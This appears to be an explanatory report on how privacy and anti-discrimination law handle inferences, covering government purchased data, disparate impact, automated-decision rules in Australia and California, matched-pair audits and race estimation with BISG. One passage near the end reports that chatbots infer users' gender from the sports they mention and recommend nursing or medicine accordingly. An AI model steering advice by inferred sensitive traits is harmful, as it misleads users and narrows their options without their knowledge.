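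Search limits apply to data an agency already holds, however the agency obtained it. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden's office that it kept American phone locations in a separate database, and that staff had received permission to search it only five times in two and a half years. Internal rules like this work only if the agency follows them. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules on purchased location data, and that an employee had used such data to track colleagues.

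AI also makes it harder to define a search. A person usually looks up one phone at a time, but an agency could ask a model to search the whole database for anyone whose movements looked unusual. If the rules counted that as a single search, one approval could expose everyone in the data. A limit on searches would have to cover automated analysis as well as searches for a particular person. Congress has been reluctant to pass even simpler limits. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant before searching foreign-intelligence intercepts for Americans' communications failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

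Anthropic's terms were the broadest, because they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans with Claude whether the data was purchased, public or already in government files. They were also the hardest to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes them as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or the risk scores that the government version of Claude assigned to them, so it could not monitor these accounts as it does those of ordinary customers.

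The Department could also avoid the terms by using another company's model. It had a deal with OpenAI four days after Hegseth's ultimatum, but replacing Claude took longer. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Department was still moving its classified work to other suppliers.

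## Rules on decisions, and how breaches are detected

The Department of Defense could avoid Anthropic's terms by switching to another company's model. A rule on decisions is harder to avoid, because it applies to what an organisation does to a person, whichever data and model it uses.

Such a rule can apply even when the inference is wrong. Jeffrey Heffernan, a police detective in New Jersey, picked up a mayoral candidate's yard sign for his bedridden mother. His superiors concluded that he supported the candidate and demoted him. In 2016 the US Supreme Court ruled that he could sue the city because it had acted for a political reason, even though he had taken no part in the campaign.

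Heffernan's superiors knew why they had demoted him, but a company that rejects people on a model's advice may not know why it rejected them. Under some discrimination laws, a decision can therefore be unlawful because of its results as well as the reasons for it.

### Unequal results without a bad motive

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating somebody worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Using a proxy for the trait counts as disparate treatment only if the organisation uses the proxy because of that link. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification.

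The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they had anything to do with performance. Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991, and a case now has up to three steps:

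1. The worker shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful practice that would have served the same purpose.

This covers proxies well, because nobody has to prove that a model inferred anyone's race. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. Its model had used the loan default rate among former students of an applicant's college, which the attorney general said penalised black and Hispanic applicants.

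However, disparate-impact law does not ban every proxy. An employer can keep one that predicts performance well enough to pass the second step, and better models may make that easier.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. RISMedia (2026) quotes its policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Trump administration argues that fear of disparate-impact claims leads companies to consider race so that their results look balanced, and that doing so is itself unequal treatment. In 2025 the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination told its staff to close cases that rested only on disparate impact. Workers can still sue, because the 1991 law remains in force.

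In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls this a historic retreat from nearly 50 years of enforcement. Lenders can no longer face federal penalties for unintentional discrimination by their algorithms, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. A lender that deliberately used postcodes to exclude black applicants would still break the law, but one whose model learned to do so by itself probably would not.

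Two advocacy groups and two companies have asked a court to overturn the change. The companies have a commercial interest because their services include helping lenders find bias in their models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July, and the last written arguments are due in January 2027. According to the same article, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the CFPB may win because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. States such as Massachusetts, California and New Jersey still have their own strict rules.

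### Genetic information

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, and employers from using it in decisions about workers. It also restricts collection by generally barring employers from asking for or buying genetic information.

The Act's definition of genetic information includes one important proxy, the medical history of a person's relatives, so an employer may not reject somebody because their mother had Huntington's disease. But the rest of the definition mainly covers genetic tests and services. If a model estimated someone's risk of an inherited disease from their speech or shopping, the estimate would probably fall outside the definition, even if it were as accurate as a genetic test.

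The Act also does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, where companies have a strong financial reason to estimate who will become ill. Florida extended protection to those policies in 2020, but only for genetic information as state law defines it.

### Adverts aimed at sensitive traits

Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exception for people who consent. It applies to platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, but not to a shop that emails its own customers.

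Because the ban uses the GDPR's definition of sensitive data, it probably covers proxies that reveal a protected trait. *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes how advertisers on X could target or exclude people using labels based on their interests. The energy company TotalEnergies excluded people interested in Green politicians and "kosher" products, and Dell excluded people who engaged with the label "#lesbian". The European Commission itself used labels to exclude people by their politics. Nine organisations have complained to national regulators.

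Labels like these are fairly easy to find, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti identified a much less visible proxy in the system X uses to recommend accounts to follow. The system represents each user as a list of numbers, and one combination of those numbers closely tracked whether the user was on the political left or right. X's engineers apparently did not design the system to do this. An advertising system that worked the same way could choose an audience by political opinion without storing a political label.

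The researchers then removed that combination from the model. Its recommendations became more politically diverse and no less relevant. But they had found the combination by using political positions inferred for many users, and a platform that did the same might break the GDPR. They suggest that platforms instead use politicians and parties, whose positions are public, as reference points.

### Prices set for one customer

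Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The EU has had a similar rule for online sales since 2022. Both rules cover prices based on proxies, because almost any personal data can trigger the duty to notify. But businesses do not have to disclose which data they used or what they inferred, and neither rule limits how much more they may charge.

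A postcode can be a poor proxy for what a customer can afford. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), gives a hypothetical example in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). An online bookshop charges a freelance artist $100 for a book because he lives on an expensive street, although he cannot afford that price. His friend in a country town pays $35. The OAIC asked the public how large such a difference would have to be before it significantly affected someone's interests.

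The regulator's later guidance limits the duty to "significant goods or services", according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. Charging someone more for a novel may therefore fall outside the duty, even if the shop makes the same wrong guess about thousands of people.

### New duties on automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. California's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 and give people more rights, but cover fewer decisions.

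| | Australia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests | Lending, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| Software advises a person who decides | Covered if the software is a key factor | Not covered if the person is genuinely involved |
| What people learn | The kinds of data and decisions, in a privacy policy | A notice before use, and an explanation on request |
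| What people can do about it | No new right | Opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human |

In OAIC's examples, a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline would count if staff relied on the scores to decide whom to help first, but one that only calculated a caller's age from a date of birth would not. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) notes that the Australian rule is broader than the GDPR, which focuses on decisions "based solely on automated processing". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that difference in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

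California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, says the duties it imposes on companies apply only to decisions made without human involvement. Companies can therefore avoid them by having someone review each result, but that person must understand the output, have the authority to change the decision, and do more than click "approve".

Suppose an employer buys a score that predicts how long each applicant will stay in the job, and the score is lower for women who seem likely to be pregnant. In Australia, the employer's policy might say that software uses applicants' work history and data from other companies to draw up a shortlist. An applicant in California could learn more, because people there can ask which inputs a business used and why, according to JD Supra's *California’s 2026 CCPA Regulations*. She could then find out that her score was low, but perhaps not that it was linked to likely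 pregnancy, which the employer might not know either.

Both sets of rules also protect commercial secrets. OAIC says companies need not disclose confidential commercial information about their systems, and Coblentz expected California to exempt trade secrets in the same way.

Targeted adverts are another gap in the rules on decisions. The OAIC describes a job site that shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men, so that a qualified woman never sees it, and asks whether this is a "decision". Australian lawmakers' notes suggest that targeted adverts can count as decisions if they limit access to work. In California, targeted advertising alone does not count as a decision.

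Disclosure duties also depend on organisations obeying them. In October 2025 the OAIC checked 23 government agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions and a separate duty to publish information about their operations. Only 17% had disclosed that they used automated decisions. Another 9% were probably using them without disclosing it, and the OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% used them. The regulator now has stronger powers and announced its first infringement and compliance notices on 3 December (OAIC, 2026).

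In *The ADM moment*, privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min argues that rights over automated decisions will last as AI improves, because they are based on self-determination rather than on the machine's mistakes. This is a good argument for a right to contest a decision. It gives less support to Australia's rule, which lets people read about decisions but gives them no new way to object. In July 2026, Western Australia went further for its own public bodies, requiring them to notify people and let them ask for human intervention.

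### Harm without a decision

Some inferences do harm without any organisation making a decision about a person, such as whether to offer them a loan or a job. A dossier that reveals an affair can end a marriage. A violent man can use an AI agent to find the town where his former partner now lives. Criminal laws against stalking apply to what he does next, but by then he already has the information.

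People may also change their behaviour because they think someone could be drawing conclusions about them. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after newspapers revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. Readers could not know whether an agency had recorded their visits. A promise that the government would never use those records in a decision might not have reassured them.

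Advice can cause harm too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that chatbots infer users' gender from the sports they mention, and are more likely to recommend nursing to ballet dancers and medicine to wrestlers. Nobody has rejected the dancer, who can still study medicine, so a law on admissions or hiring would not apply. To prevent this kind of harm, a rule has to limit either the data or the inference.

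### What an investigator can observe

Regulators, journalists and researchers can usually investigate collection and decisions much more easily than inferences.

| Stage | Evidence it leaves | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Software, contracts and stored records | Install an app and record what it sends |
| Inference | Sometimes a stored score, sometimes only brief activity inside a model | Very little without access to the model |
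| Decision | Offers, refusals and prices | Compare how the organisation treats different people |

Breaches of collection rules leave the most direct evidence. If a flashlight app sends its users' locations to a broker, a researcher can see the data leave the phone, and evidence from a single phone may be enough to prove the breach. A regulator can also demand the contract and the broker's files.

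An inference may exist only while a model is producing an answer. The researchers could detect the political pattern in X's system because X had published some of its code and they had gathered data from users. Most companies publish neither their code nor data from their users. A regulator can order a company to hand over its model, but the regulator still has to know which trait to look for.

The person affected by a decision usually notices the result. But one refusal is weak evidence of discrimination, because lenders turn down people of every race. An investigator has to compare many decisions, either by creating test cases or by studying real ones.

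### A matched-pair audit

In a matched-pair audit, the investigator sends an organisation two applications that are the same in every relevant respect except one. Agan and Starr used this method to study job callbacks. For example, an investigator could send a lender 500 pairs of loan applications. Both applications in a pair would list the same income, debts and address, but one applicant would have a typically white name and the other a typically black name.

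| What the lender does | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Approves both | 280 |
| Refuses both | 140 |
| Approves only the applicant with the white name | 55 |
| Approves only the applicant with the black name | 25 |

The lender approves 335 of the applicants with white names (67%) and 305 of those with black names (61%). The evidence that names matter comes from the 80 pairs in which it approves only one applicant. It approves the one with the white name in 55 of those pairs and the one with the black name in 25. If names made no difference, the pairs should divide about equally, and a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in a thousand audits.

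A small audit can easily miss the same problem. In an audit of 50 pairs, the lender might treat the two names differently in eight, favouring the white name in six and the black name in two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

The audit doesn't require access to the lender's model, and it works whether an employee or an algorithm reacted to the names. But it can miss proxies. Both applicants in each pair have the same address, so a lender that used postcodes in place of race would treat them alike and pass. The investigator could send more pairs that differ only in postcode, but would have to guess which of hundreds of possible proxies to test. An outsider also cannot easily give an invented applicant a convincing purchase history in a data broker's files.

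To find the combined effect of all the proxies, an investigator has to compare outcomes for real applicants. Suppose an employer invites 60% of its white applicants to an interview and 42% of its black applicants. The second rate is 70% of the first. US guidelines from 1978 treat anything below 80% as a sign of disparate impact, so the employer would have to justify its method. Calculating those rates requires knowing or estimating each applicant's race.

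### Estimating race to test for bias

Bias testing therefore conflicts with data minimisation. American mortgage lenders must collect data on applicants' race, partly so that regulators can check for discrimination. For most other loans, federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race.

Regulators and lenders have therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two sets of census figures using Bayes' rule, just as the earlier examples combined cues for a hidden trait:

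odds from surname and address = odds from surname × (share of the country's black residents who live in the area ÷ share of its white residents who live there).

Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either black or white, and that 40% of people with a certain surname are black. The odds that a borrower with this name is black are 40 to 60. If the share of the country's black residents who live in the borrower's neighbourhood is six times the share of its white residents who live there, the odds become 240 to 60, or a probability of 80%.

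Many individual estimates are wrong or uncertain. In 2014 the consultancy Charles River Associates tested BISG on mortgage applicants whose race lenders had recorded. When the consultancy counted applicants as black only if BISG gave a probability of at least 80%, it identified fewer than a quarter of the black applicants. A lenders' trade association that wanted regulators to stop using BISG had paid for the study, but the method would be expected to miss many black applicants, since many black Americans have common surnames and live in mixed areas.

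The CFPB avoided the threshold by using the probabilities directly, so that a borrower with an 80% chance of being black counted as eight tenths of a black borrower. This uses everybody's data, but it can still give the wrong total if, for example, the white residents of a mostly black neighbourhood are more likely than their neighbours to apply for a loan. The industry study found that this method overstated the number of black borrowers by about two fifths.

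BISG's errors can make discrimination look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of black applicants, and that of the people BISG labels black, 80% are black and the rest are white. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the lender will appear to approve 54% of black applicants (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70%), which hides part of the gap. But BISG is most likely to identify black applicants who live in mostly black neighbourhoods. If those applicants are poorer than other black applicants, the gap may look too large.

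In 2013 the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million to settle federal claims that minority borrowers had paid more for their loans. Ally had no record of borrowers' race, so the government used BISG to find the disparity. It later used BISG to decide who should receive money, and some white borrowers got cheques. An estimate good enough to show a pattern across hundreds of thousands of loans may be too weak to show which borrowers were harmed.

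BISG is a form of substitution, and a lender could use the same estimate to discriminate, so safeguards have to control who sees it. Airbnb has an outside partner judge guests' perceived race from their names and photos, and keeps the results away from hosts and from its ordinary business. It reported that guests perceived as black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white.

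Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly lets developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it within the company and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Without some record of people's traits, however, a regulator will find it hard to check a year later whether the correction has lasted.
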